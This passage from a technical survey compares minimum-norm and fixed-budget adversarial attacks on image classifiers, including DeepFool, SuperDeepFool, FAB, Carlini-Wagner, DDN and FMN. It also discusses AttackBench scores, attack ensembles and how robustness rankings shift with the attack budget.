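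The comparison with the gradient sign method is less fair, for two reasons. First, the sign step is the best linearised step under l_inf, but it can be long under l_2, even on an affine classifier. Suppose one feature has a gradient of 10 and 99 others have a gradient of 0.1. To lower the margin by 1, a sign step has to move every feature by 0.05, which gives an l_2 length of 0.50, while the best l_2 step has a length of 0.10. The choice of norm alone can produce a fivefold gap, about the size of the gap in the table for Network in Network.

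The gap was smaller on all four networks tested when perturbations were measured under l_inf and each attack used the step suited to that norm. For Network in Network, the relative sizes were 0.008 for DeepFool and 0.024 for the gradient sign method, a factor of three instead of five. For LeNet on CIFAR-10, they were 0.015 and 0.028.

The other problem is that DeepFool fitted the size of the change to each image, while the gradient sign method used one epsilon for all images, the smallest that made the network wrong on 90% of them. Suppose ten images need sign steps of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10. A single epsilon has to be 0.09 to fool nine of them, but the ten individual steps average 0.055. In this example, using a single epsilon makes the method look 64% worse, even though the directions of its steps are the same.

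Carlini and Wagner later searched for the smallest successful epsilon for each image. On CIFAR-10, the sign step still needed an average l_inf change of 0.015, compared with 0.0078 when they repeated it in small steps. On ImageNet, single and repeated steps both averaged 0.004, the smallest change that an 8-bit image can represent. Taking several steps probably finds smaller changes on many networks, but the 2015 figures exaggerate the benefit.

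Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also trained their networks for five more epochs on altered images. Training on DeepFool's images increased the average distance to the boundary by about 50% for the MNIST networks and 40% for Network in Network. Training on images from the gradient sign method sometimes reduced this distance, and raised Network in Network's error rate on ordinary images from 11.5% to 21.2%. They suspected that the sign method's changes were too large, and found support for this when doubling and tripling DeepFool's changes made training less effective. However, they also measured the distances with DeepFool, so part of the gain could be resistance to DeepFool itself.

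### Why the answer need not be the smallest change

DeepFool is a greedy algorithm. At each step it takes the shortest route from the current point to the estimated decision boundary, without accounting for how far that point already is from the original input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the total change may not be minimal.

Another problem is that DeepFool's formulas leave out the box constraint. Suppose the input in the two-feature example is (0, 0.9), where the margin is 0.6. The first step leads to (−0.072, 0.804), and clipping moves the point back to (0, 0.804), where the margin is still 0.216. Clipping also cancels the change to the first feature in every later step, so each step leaves 36% of the previous margin. The attack therefore approaches (0, 0.75) gradually, although a step that changed only the second feature could reach it immediately.

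Even without a box constraint, DeepFool may stop at a boundary point that isn't the closest to the original input. If the boundary is smooth, the smallest change r meets it at a right angle. DeepFool's first step follows the gradient at the original input, which may differ in direction from the gradient at the boundary.

When the boundary is curved, DeepFool can stop at a point that is not the nearest one. Suppose the margin is 1 − r1 − r1·r2, where r1 and r2 are the changes to two features. At the start, the margin is 1 and its gradient is (−1, 0), so DeepFool moves to (1, 0). The margin there is zero, and the attack stops with a change of length 1. The gradient at (1, 0) is (−1, −1), at 45 degrees to the path, so this is not the nearest boundary point. The nearest is (0.724, 0.380), only 0.818 from the start. The attack takes one step and involves no clipping, so the extra length comes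 entirely from using the gradient at the start.

### Two tests of DeepFool, and SuperDeepFool

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues turned these geometric facts into two tests that don't require knowing the true minimum. In the first, they multiply the change by a factor slightly below 1. If the change is minimal, any shorter version should leave the label as it was. When they tried this with DeepFool on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet18 network, the share of fooled images fell sharply only when the factor reached about 0.9. DeepFool had therefore often gone about 10% too far even along its own direction, probably because its last step lands past the boundary.

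The second test measures the cosine of the angle between the change and the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The cosine is 1 for a minimal change. For DeepFool it averaged 0.89 on LeNet but only 0.14 on ResNet18 and 0.21 on a larger network, WRN-28-10. A cosine of 0.14 means an angle of 82 degrees, so on ResNet18 DeepFool's change was almost parallel to the boundary where it crossed.

SuperDeepFool corrects the angle by adding a projection to DeepFool:

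1. Run DeepFool until the label changes, at a point x.
2. Compute the gradient w of the margin at x, which gives the normal to the boundary there.
3. Keep only the part of the total change that points along w. The new point is x0 + ((x − x0)·w / ‖w‖_2²)·w, where x0 is the original input.
4. If the label at the new point is correct again, return to step 1 from there. Otherwise stop.

In the bent-boundary example, DeepFool first stops at (1, 0). The normal there points along (1, 1), so the projection moves the point to (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is 0.25. DeepFool starts again from this point and crosses the boundary at (0.65, 0.55). The table continues the calculation.

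| DeepFool run | End point | Length of change | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.000 | 0.71 |
| 2 | (0.650, 0.550) | 0.851 | 0.95 |
| 3 | (0.758, 0.319) | 0.823 | 0.992 |
| 4 | (0.710, 0.408) | 0.819 | 0.999 |
| Exact minimum | (0.724, 0.380) | 0.818 | 1 |

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tried other combinations of DeepFool steps and projections on a CIFAR-10 network. DeepFool alone gave a median distance of 0.15 with 14 gradient computations. One DeepFool step followed by one projection gave 0.13, and one step followed by three projections gave 0.14. Running DeepFool to the boundary before each projection gave 0.10 with 32 gradient computations. They suggest that repeated projections undo progress towards the boundary, since each projection shortens the change.

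On ResNet18 the average cosine rose from 0.14 to 0.72, and on WRN-28-10 from 0.21 to 0.80. A cosine of 0.80 is still an angle of 37 degrees, so many of SuperDeepFool's changes can't be minimal either. A search along the line back to the original input helps DeepFool more than SuperDeepFool. On WRN-28-10 it reduced DeepFool's distance from 0.19 to 0.16 and SuperDeepFool's from 0.10 to 0.09. Most of DeepFool's excess distance on that network therefore came from the direction of the change, not from overshooting.

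The smallest change must meet the decision boundary at a right angle, but not every change that does so is the smallest. For example, if the margin is 1 − r1 − r2², DeepFool goes from the origin to (1, 0). The gradient there is parallel to the path, so SuperDeepFool's projection changes nothing, and it would return this change. The boundary points (0.5, 0.71) and (0.5, −0.71) are only 0.87 from the origin, which makes the returned change 15% too long.

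DeepFool's errors also vary between networks, so using it to compare them is risky. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that passes on only the largest value in each small patch. Pooling raised the median distance found by DeepFool from 0.40 to 0.90, but raised the median found by SuperDeepFool only from 0.16 to 0.21. A researcher who used only DeepFool would conclude that pooling more than doubled the network's robustness, when most of the increase came from DeepFool's failure to find closer boundary points.

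### FAB: staying close to the original input

An earlier repair of DeepFool deals with the box as well as the path. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, keep DeepFool's choice of the nearest linearised boundary but change what happens next. Their attack, FAB, works as follows:

1. Find the point of the estimated boundary that lies inside the box and is nearest to the current point.
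2. Find the point of the same boundary inside the box that is nearest to the original input.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two, or slightly beyond it.
4. If the label has changed, store the point if it is the closest so far, then move a tenth of the way back to the original input.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of iterations.

The projection in the first two steps is exact. For the input (0, 0.9) in the two-feature example, it goes straight to (0, 0.75), the point that DeepFool approaches only gradually. With n features, the projection takes about as much computation as sorting n numbers, far less than running a large network. If the estimated boundary doesn't pass through the box, FAB moves to the corner of the box closest to that boundary.

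The weight on the original input's projection is d/(d + d0), capped at a fixed maximum, where d and d0 are the distances of the current point and the original input from the estimated boundary. The weight is small when the current point is close to the boundary. Croce and Hein justify this by noting that the linearisation is accurate near the current point but may be poor near the original input.

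In the bent-boundary example, FAB's first step also leads to (1, 0), because the current point is still the original input. The label has changed, so the attack moves back to (0.9, 0). The boundary estimated from there is r1 + 0.9·r2 = 1. The nearest point on it to the current position is (0.955, 0.050), and the nearest to the original input is (0.552, 0.497). The attack moves to a weighted average of these two points. The second gets a weight of 0.074/(0.074 + 0.743), or 0.09, which gives (0.919, 0.090). The label is wrong there, and the length of the perturbation has fallen from 1 to 0.923. SuperDeepFool's second run reached a shorter length, 0.851, but FAB can keep making small moves along the boundary for as many iterations as the attacker allows.

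After the last iteration, FAB searches the line between the best point and the original input. It uses the margins at the two ends to estimate where the line crosses the boundary, and repeats the estimate three times. The attacker can also restart from a random point at half the best distance found so far.

Croce and Hein tested FAB's changes to DeepFool separately on an MNIST network trained to resist l_inf attacks. Adding only the pull towards the original input improved on DeepFool, while using only the backward move of step 4 worked less well than using both. Multiplying the logits by a constant does not affect FAB, because the constant cancels when the gap is divided by its gradient. The same is true of DeepFool if the attacker applies it to logits, so neither attack is affected by the form of gradient masking that makes PGD fail on very confident networks.

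FAB inherits DeepFool's weakness of needing the gradients of all the classes at every iteration. A version that aims at one class at a time avoids this, but has to repeat the whole attack for each class it tries.

### Carlini and Wagner: a penalty with a searched weight

The other successors don't estimate where the boundary is. Carlini and Wagner return to the weighted sum that Szegedy's group used, and solve this problem for each wrong class:

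minimise ‖r‖_2² + c · max(G(x + r), 0)

Here G is the largest logit among the non-target classes minus the logit of the target class. The second term is positive until the attack succeeds and zero afterwards. The weight c now multiplies the loss instead of the distance, so a larger c makes success more likely.

In the two-feature example, the cut-off at zero lets any weight c of at least 0.064 find the minimum change of 0.16. There is only one wrong class, so G is the margin. A smaller c leaves the margin positive, and the attack fails. A larger c doesn't push the solution past the boundary, because that would add distance without reducing the cut-off term, which is already zero there. Without the cut-off, only c = 0.064 would give the right answer.

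That calculation assumes a perfect optimiser. In practice, when c is large, the first steps of gradient descent move the image towards the wrong class and do little to keep the change small, so the attack may end at a point on the boundary that is farther from the original image than necessary. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and always succeeded with c above 1 but produced larger changes. They therefore use a modified binary search to find the smallest c that works, running up to 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser for each value. For 70% of images, the change found this way was within 5% of the best one over all values of c, and for 98% it was within 30%.

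Using logits instead of probabilities makes a single c workable. A loss based on probabilities is almost flat around an image that the network classifies with confidence, so c must be very large for the attack to change the image. Nearer the boundary, the gradient is much larger, and the same c makes the loss far outweigh the distance term. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about one millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example. The logit gap changes at a much steadier rate between these two points.

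To satisfy the box constraint, they replace each feature with (tanh(vi) + 1)/2 and search over vi, which can be any number. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the feature stays between 0 and 1. A vi of 0 gives 0.5, and a vi of 2 gives 0.98. This avoids clipping, which can disrupt an optimiser that uses momentum. But almost black and almost white pixels change slowly, because a feature with value z responds to vi at a rate of 2z(1 − z), which is 0.5 in the middle of the range but only 0.02 at z = 0.01. In their tests, the way of handling the box constraint mattered less than the choice of loss, at least for the best losses.

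Optimisers work with continuous values, but an image file stores brightness as whole numbers. Carlini and Wagner round each pixel at the end, and if rounding makes the attack fail, they adjust one pixel at a time until it works again.

The l_0 attack uses the l_2 attack to reduce the number of changed pixels. It runs the l_2 attack, finds the pixel whose change contributes least to the wrong label, fixes that pixel at its original value, and repeats until the l_2 attack fails. Under l_inf, penalising the norm directly works badly because it pushes down only the largest change. If two pixels have changed by nearly the same amount, the optimiser lowers one, the other becomes the largest, and the two keep swapping places. The l_inf attack instead penalises every change above a threshold, and lowers the threshold by a tenth each time all the changes fall below it.

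With this method, Carlini and Wagner found a successful targeted attack for every image they tried, both on ordinary networks and on networks protected by defensive distillation. That defence had reportedly cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues later ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on a verifiably robust MNIST network, where it succeeded on only 4.6% of the digits after 90,000 gradient computations, while SuperDeepFool succeeded on all of them with 52 gradient computations.

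Carlini and Wagner also reported much smaller changes than DeepFool's, with average l_2 distances of 0.17 against 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 against 0.91 on ImageNet. Their DeepFool figures look too high. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues measured 0.18 for DeepFool on CIFAR-10 and 0.38 on ImageNet in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018), using the same CIFAR-10 architecture and the same kind of ImageNet network. Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of DeepFool, while Rony and colleagues took theirs from a public library, so the software may explain much of the difference.

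### DDN and FMN: a radius that follows success and failure

The search for c is slow because the right value varies so much between images. In tests by Rony and colleagues on MNIST, it ranged from 1/2048 to 32. They remove the weight altogether in an attack called decoupled direction and norm (DDN), which uses the gradient only to choose a direction and sets the length of the change by a separate rule:

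1. Start with no change and a radius of 1.
2. Take a step along the cross-entropy gradient, scaled to a chosen length so that the size of the gradient doesn't matter.
3. If the current input already has a wrong label, shrink the radius by 5%. If not, increase it by 5%.
4. Rescale the total change so that its l_2 length equals the radius, and clip the result to the box.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and return the shortest change that produced a wrong label.

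In the two-feature example, the gradient always has the same direction, so only the radius changes. It grows to 1.05, then shrinks at every step until it reaches 0.166 at step 37. The next radius, 0.157, is too small. From then on, the attack alternates between success and failure, and each pair of steps multiplies the radius by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975. By step 63, it has succeeded with a radius of 0.1604, within 0.3% of the exact distance of 0.16.

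When the boundary is curved, alternating between gradient steps and rescaling also improves the direction. Suppose DDN is at (1, 0) in the bent-boundary example, where the gradient is at 45 degrees to the path. A step of length 0.1 leads to (1.071, 0.071), and rescaling to a radius of 0.95 gives (0.948, 0.063). The label is still wrong, and the change has turned slightly towards the nearest boundary point. The turning stops only when the gradient is parallel to the change, which is the same right-angle condition as before.

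Each reduction is 5% because 100 of them shrink a radius of 1 to 0.006. That is just small enough, once rounding is taken into account, to find an adversarial example that differs from the original in one value by one brightness level.

DDN needed far less computation than Carlini and Wagner's attack. On MNIST, DDN reached a median distance of 1.45 with 100 gradients, while the older attack needed about 54,000 to reach 1.41. On 1,000 ImageNet images, DDN took less than 10 minutes and the older attack took more than 35 hours.

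DeepFool gave mixed results in the same tests. On MNIST it succeeded on only 75.4% of the digits within 100 iterations, but on ImageNet it had the smallest median distance, 0.27 against 0.32 for DDN. This probably doesn't mean that DeepFool's search was better, because the two attacks were solving different problems. DDN rounded every image to 256 brightness levels at each step, so its changes, unlike DeepFool's, were sure to remain when the image was saved in an ordinary file. A change of length 0.27, spread evenly over the 268,203 values of one of these images, moves each value by about an eighth of a level, and rounding would erase it.

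DDN works only for l_2. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) extend the idea to l_0, l_1 and l_inf in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*. Their attack, FMN, treats the radius as an upper limit, as PGD does, so it leaves shorter changes as they are. DDN always rescales the change to exactly the radius, which makes exploration hard when only a few features should change. Under l_0, FMN keeps the allowed number of largest changes and sets the rest to zero.

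FMN also chooses its radius differently. Until it first succeeds, it sets the radius to the current size of the change plus the estimated remaining distance, which is the margin divided by the dual norm of the margin's gradient. In the curved example this gives radii of 0.0333 and 0.0381, the same values as DeepFool's steps. After the first success, FMN shrinks the radius when the label is wrong and increases it when the label is correct. The percentage change falls during the run, for example from 5% to 0.01%, so the radii on either side of the boundary close in on it, while DDN's stay 5% apart. FMN follows the gradient of the margin instead of cross-entropy. It can also start from an image of another class, after a short binary search for a point near the boundary.

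Pintor and colleagues tested how much each attack depends on its settings by tuning them first for each image, then once for the whole dataset. On an MNIST network trained with PGD, the median l_1 distance that FMN found rose from 2.95 to 4.18 when all images shared the same settings. FAB's rose from 3.08 to 225.7. FAB has no step size to tune, but this result suggests its other settings and starting points can determine whether it works. The effect was much smaller under l_2, where FAB's median rose from 1.36 to 1.59 on the same network and FMN's from 1.23 to 1.42.

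FMN was slightly weaker than DDN under l_2 on a verifiably robust MNIST network, with a median perturbation size of 0.94 against 0.79 even after tuning for each image. Pintor and colleagues think that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original digits hindered its first steps. *HO-FMN* (2024) addresses the start of the search by setting the initial radius to infinity, which leaves the perturbation's size unlimited until the attack finds a misclassified input. It also tunes FMN's loss, optimiser and step-size schedule.

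## How the two families compare when measured

Suppose one paper reports that a fixed-budget attack fools a network on 60% of images at an l_inf budget of 8/255, and another reports that a minimum-norm attack fools the same network with a median l_inf change of 0.025. These figures don't show which attack is stronger. The budget of 8/255 is about 0.031, which is above the median, so the second attack could succeed within it on anywhere from 50% to 100% of images, a range that includes the first attack's 60%.

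It helps to report both the median l_inf distance and the robust accuracy for every attack, as Dong and colleagues did in 2019 for eight CIFAR-10 models. The table shows four of these models, with the distance first and the robust accuracy at 8/255 second. TRADES is another form of adversarial training, and the last model is a group of networks trained to give diverse predictions.

| Model | Gradient sign method | Basic iterative method | DeepFool |
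|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.005, 21.6% | 0.002, 0.0% | 0.003, 0.0% |
| PGD training | 0.039, 56.0% | 0.030, 48.3% | 0.040, 56.5% |
| TRADES | 0.047, 60.9% | 0.037, 56.8% | 0.047, 60.6% |
| Diverse group | 0.037, 56.0% | 0.008, 12.2% | 0.016, 28.7% |

On the ordinary network, the basic iterative method and DeepFool both reduced robust accuracy to zero, but their median perturbations differed. The gradient sign method's median was about a sixth of 8/255, yet the attack still failed on more than a fifth of the images at 8/255, which the median alone doesn't show. On the two adversarially trained networks, DeepFool did no better than a single gradient step.

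Even together, the two figures don't show how close an attack came to the smallest change that would have worked.

### AttackBench and its optimality score

Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to measure all attacks on one scale. It wraps the target network in code that counts forward and backward passes and limits the total to 2,000 per image. Most attacks use one of each per step, so they can run for about 1,000 steps. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, which prevents further progress without crashing the attack's software. The wrapper also records the smallest successful change found during the run, even if the attack returns a worse one.

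A minimum-norm attack can use all 2,000 passes in one run, but a fixed-budget attack has to be run repeatedly to find the smallest budget at which it succeeds. Under l_inf, the search starts at 1/255, doubles the budget after a failure or halves it after a success, and bisects once it has found both a budget that fails and one that succeeds. The search takes ten runs, which leaves only about 100 steps for each and puts fixed-budget attacks at a disadvantage.

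For each image, the benchmark then takes the smallest distance that any attack found. These distances give the best known robustness curve, which reaches zero at some budget E. An attack's score compares its own curve with the best one:

score = (A · E − area under the attack's curve) / (A · E − area under the best curve)

Here A is the network's ordinary accuracy, and both areas cover budgets from 0 to E. An attack scores 100% if it matches the best distance on every image and 0% if it finds no adversarial example within E.

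The five inputs used earlier had true distances of 0, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.20, and the attack found 0, 0.04, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.20. If the pooled attacks find all the true distances, A is 0.8, E is 0.20 and A · E is 0.16. The area under each curve equals the average distance, with any distance above E counted as E, so it is 0.072 for the best curve and 0.082 for the attack. Subtracting each area from 0.16 gives 0.088 for the best curve and 0.078 for the attack, so the score is 0.078/0.088, or 89%. If the attack had failed on the fourth input, its distance would count as 0.20 and the score would be 70%.

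A single very robust input can raise the score towards 100%. If the last distance were 1.0 instead of 0.20, and the attack found it exactly, the same errors on the other inputs would give a score of 98%. Cinà and colleagues intend errors to count for less on robust networks, which are harder to attack. But an attack can then score 98% even with a 50% error in an individual distance, as for the fourth input here.

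The score also depends on the other attacks in the pool. If none of them had found a distance below 0.04 for the second input, the same attack would score 91% instead of 89% with the same results.

### Which attacks lead

AttackBench covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six public libraries and the original code. Cinà and colleagues ran all 102 implementations with default settings on five CIFAR-10 networks, and 35 of them on four ImageNet networks. The table gives the two highest average scores under each norm.

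| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| l_0 | σ-zero 98.4%, FMN 85.3% | σ-zero 99.8%, FMN 87.5% |
| l_1 | PDPGD 93.2%, Auto-PGD 90.9% | Auto-PGD 98.0%, PDPGD 97.3% |
| l_2 | DDN 92.9%, Auto-PGD 92.9% | DDN 98.6%, targeted Auto-PGD 98.1% |
| l_inf | Targeted Auto-PGD 97.6%, Auto-PGD 97.5% | Targeted Auto-PGD 99.2%, PDPGD and FMN 98.2% |

σ-zero and PDPGD are minimum-norm attacks. σ-zero is made for the l_0 norm, and PDPGD adjusts the change to the input and the weight on its misclassification penalty together.

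Neither family is better overall. Minimum-norm attacks lead clearly under l_0, and the two families are close under l_1 and l_2. Fixed-budget attacks take the first four places under l_inf on CIFAR-10, even though the search over budgets divides their passes among ten runs. Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein designed for a single budget, is therefore also one of the best ways to find a small change.

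Some of the benchmark's creators also designed σ-zero, DDN and FMN, so they had an interest in the result. Bias is less of a concern because Auto-PGD scored high and the code is public.

Nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the step length, and many shorten their steps during the run. But the basic iterative method and PGD, which use a fixed step, still came third and fourth under l_inf on CIFAR-10, at 94.6% and 93.2%.

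Attacks with similar scores can differ in speed. On ImageNet under l_1, Auto-PGD scored 0.7 percentage points higher than PDPGD but took about three times as long.

### The gradient sign method, PGD and DeepFool on one scale

The next table gives l_inf scores on the five CIFAR-10 networks. The PGD and FMN scores come from the AdvLib library, the DeepFool scores from Foolbox, and the Auto-PGD scores from the original code.

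| Network | Gradient sign | PGD | Auto-PGD | DeepFool | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.2% | 96.9% | 99.0% | 67.0% | 96.9% |
| Certified defence | 84.1% | 94.2% | 97.8% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 62.1% | 97.3% | 99.0% | 27.0% | 95.1% |
| Largest activations only | 51.8% | 81.9% | 93.2% | 0.9% | 81.1% |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 60.3% | 95.9% | 98.4% | 59.7% | 98.7% |
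| Average | 62.9% | 93.2% | 97.5% | 46.8% | 90.4% |

DeepFool had a lower average than the gradient sign method, but which method did better depended on the network. DeepFool was better on the ordinary network, about equal on the one trained with extra data, and much worse on two others. Under l_2, its average was slightly higher, at 40.6% compared with 37.9% for the gradient sign method.

A success rate without a limit on distance can mislead. On the network that keeps only its largest activations, DeepFool left 91.8% of the images misclassified but scored 0.9%, because almost all the changes it found were far larger than necessary. FAB scored 0.6% on the same network and at least 96.6% on the other four. Both attacks step towards an estimated boundary, and the estimates were probably useless here because this network's output jumps as the input changes.

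The scores compare attacks that used different amounts of computation. The gradient sign method used about 60 passes per image for its whole search, and DeepFool used about 257 because it stops when the label changes. PGD used nearly all of the 2,000 it was allowed. DeepFool's low scores are therefore partly due to stopping early, although SuperDeepFool's results suggest that DeepFool has other problems too.

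### One attack, several results

Scores sometimes differed more between two implementations of the same attack than between different attacks. Under l_1 on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% with its original code and about 26% in the ART library. ART's version started from five random points instead of one, so it ran out of passes before the search reached small budgets.

On ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD code scored only 36.2% under l_2 and 39.1% under l_inf, while AdvLib's version scored 95.9% and 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original runs used cross-entropy loss and AdvLib's used the DLR loss. The loss alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since the original code scored 97.5% on CIFAR-10 under l_inf.

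AdvLib wasn't always the better choice. On the CIFAR-10 network trained with extra data, its l_2 version of PGD scored 29.4%, while TorchAttacks' version scored 94.9%.

Cinà and colleagues count five programming errors and describe three of them, all of which cause crashes:

- The original code for BB, a minimum-norm attack, crashes if any image still has the correct label after the attack's starting step.
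- DeepFool in TorchAttacks looks up a class that doesn't exist if an image's label equals the number of classes.
- The l_0 version of FMN in Foolbox reads outside its data during the projection.

They also point out that only AdvLib lets a fixed-budget attack use a different budget for each image in a batch.

TorchAttacks' Auto-PGD failed without crashing, which made the failure harder to notice. It made one forward pass on each CIFAR-10 network and computed no gradients, so robust accuracy stayed equal to ordinary accuracy. When it attacked images one at a time, it scored 98.5% and matched the best versions, which suggests a fault in how it handled batches. The benchmark's detailed results still give the failed l_inf runs scores of 56% to 66%, although the formula gives zero for an attack that finds nothing. Scores for attacks with very low success rates therefore need checking.

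In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report no new experiments but argue that a robustness certificate may be invalid if it rests on an attack with such faults. They relate this to the European Union's AI Act, which sets robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. They advise evaluators to validate library code before using it in safety-critical or regulatory work. They also maintain an online leaderboard. Its benchmark stores the distances from earlier attacks, so only the new attack has to be run when one is added.

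### Combining minimum-norm attacks

No attack scored 100% in AttackBench, so the best attack varied from image to image. Scionis and colleagues used this variation to build ensembles of minimum-norm attacks. They tested 30 defended models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, with 1,000 images per model. They chose the ensembles using 17 of the models and held out the other 13 for testing.

Their pool contains seven attacks, including versions that restart from random points or target particular wrong classes. The selection starts with an empty ensemble and, at each stage, gives more passes to whichever attack raises the average optimality score most per extra pass. They record the ensemble at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. Each version extends the previous one, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and continue later.

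The table compares the 12,000-pass ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models. The last two columns show the number of models on which the ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack, first by optimality score and then by robust accuracy at the standard budget.

| Norm | AutoAttack's mean score | Ensemble's mean score | By score | At the standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
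| l_2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| l_inf | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The ensemble's clearest gain over AutoAttack is under l_2, where it reduced robust accuracy at the standard budget by an average of 1.5 percentage points more. On one ImageNet network, robust accuracy was 15.5% under the ensemble and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Under l_inf at the standard budget, AutoAttack was ahead by an average of 0.2 points, or two images in 1,000.

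The scores aren't entirely comparable. AutoAttack returns a result for one budget and no distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. Where a robustness curve flattens near zero, a straight line between two of its points lies above it, which makes the attack look weaker. The best known curve also came from the same pool of attacks as the ensembles. Neither effect is likely to explain the l_2 result, which also appears at the standard budget, but the 0.3-point gap in mean score under l_inf is small enough to warrant caution.

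The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't reliably test defences that hide gradients or use components without useful gradients. AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack for such cases.

### A radius that adapts: minimum-norm Auto-PGD

One member of the pool combines the two families. Scionis and colleagues modified Auto-PGD so that a single run searches for the smallest successful radius, instead of starting again at each new budget. The attack still takes gradient steps and projects the result onto a ball, but changes the radius as it goes:

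1. Set the first radius to the estimated distance to the boundary, as FMN does.
2. Take an Auto-PGD step inside the ball.
3. If the label is wrong, store the change if it is the smallest so far, and shrink the radius towards the size of the smallest one found. If the label is correct, enlarge the radius.
4. Scale the step size by the same factor as the radius, and repeat with smaller and smaller adjustments to the radius.

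At Auto-PGD's usual checkpoints, the attack can halve its step size and return to the smallest successful change.

In the two-feature example under l_inf, the first radius is 0.114, which is already exact. In the curved example it is 0.0333, just short of the boundary at 0.0382. If the radius initially changes by 10% per step, it grows to 0.0367, where the label is still correct, and then to 0.0403, where the label is wrong. Smaller adjustments then bring it closer to 0.0382.

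The rule for changing the radius later also comes from FMN, while the step-size schedule and the choice of cross-entropy or DLR loss come from Auto-PGD. In the 12,000-pass ensembles, the selection assigned this attack 75% of the passes under l_1, 63% under l_inf and 24% under l_2. Combining the two families therefore seems most useful under the norms where Auto-PGD was already strong.

### How rankings change with the budget

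Dong and colleagues had already found in 2019 that the ranking of two defences could reverse as the attack budget grew. Under attack, the TRADES network was more accurate than the PGD-trained one at a budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15.

Scionis and colleagues ranked defences with AutoAttack at ten budgets and found the same problem on a larger scale. Under l_2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking as the budget changed. Under l_inf on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two places.

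Some of these changes in rank matter more than others. At the standard l_inf budget for ImageNet, AutoAttack left the top four networks with robust accuracies of 53.9%, 53.8%, 53.0% and 51.3%. The first two differ by one image in 1,000, so a swap between them means little. But a CIFAR-10 network trained against l_1, l_2 and l_inf perturbations together had 58.9% robust accuracy at the standard l_2 budget, 12 points less than a network trained only against l_inf perturbations, yet was the more robust of the two at larger budgets.

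Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index to rank defences without choosing a budget. For each image, they take the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves, and these distances give an ideal curve. A model's index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the ideal one. Under l_2, the network trained against three norms scores 60.4% and its rival scores 59.5%, even though the rival leads by 12 points at one budget.

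### Should curves replace a fixed budget?

The case for publishing curves is strong because a curve includes the result at the standard budget and also shows whether that result depends on the choice of budget. Replacing the standard budget with the area under the curve is harder to justify, because computing the area also requires choosing which budgets to include.

In the earlier example, one model has distances of 0, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.20, and the other has 0.06 on every input. The average distance is 0.072 for the first model and 0.060 for the second. The largest distances for each input are 0.06, 0.06, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.20, which average 0.092. Dividing each model's average by 0.092 gives an index of 78% for the first and 65% for the second. But against an attacker with a budget of 0.05, the second model is better, with a robust accuracy of 100% compared with 40%. The first model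 has the higher index mainly because one input stays correct up to 0.20, far beyond the attacker's budget.

Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that an area can't show whether a model is stronger at small budgets or large ones, and they advise evaluators to consider which budgets matter for their use. An evaluator who can state the attacker's limit already knows which budget matters. Without a stated limit, the standard budget is largely a convention, and the curve is a better basis for comparison.

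A curve still requires a choice of norm, and that choice can change how networks rank. The CIFAR-10 network that ranked first by the index under l_inf ranked 16th of 20 under l_2.

Fixed budgets are also useful for training. PGD training aims to lower the highest loss within a chosen ball around each image, but a minimum-norm attack returns a point near the decision boundary, which may be well inside the ball or far outside it. A point inside the ball may not have the highest loss there, and if the point is outside, the attack has used gradient steps to find a change that the defender didn't plan to resist.

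### Choosing an attack

The right attack depends on the question, and the amount of computation required varies by a factor of several thousand. The table lists the number of forward and backward passes per image. AutoAttack's figures are averages for the models that needed the fewest and the most passes, out of the 30 models across three norms.

| Question | Attack | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|
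| Which altered inputs should a network train on? | One gradient step, or PGD with seven steps | 2, or 14 |
| Does a model withstand a stated budget? | AutoAttack | 183 to 7,566 |
| Roughly how far is each input from a wrong label? | One run of DDN, FMN or minimum-norm Auto-PGD | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| How does robustness change with the budget? | An ensemble of minimum-norm attacks | 4,000 to 12,000 |

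The number of passes AutoAttack uses varies because it stops working on an image once one of its attacks succeeds. At the standard l_inf budget, it used 192 passes on a network with no robust accuracy and 6,691 on one with 67.8%. It therefore needs fewer passes than the 4,000-pass ensemble to expose a weak defence at one budget. On the second network, the ensemble reached the same 67.8% with fewer passes than AutoAttack, and also gave the rest of the curve of robust accuracy against budget.

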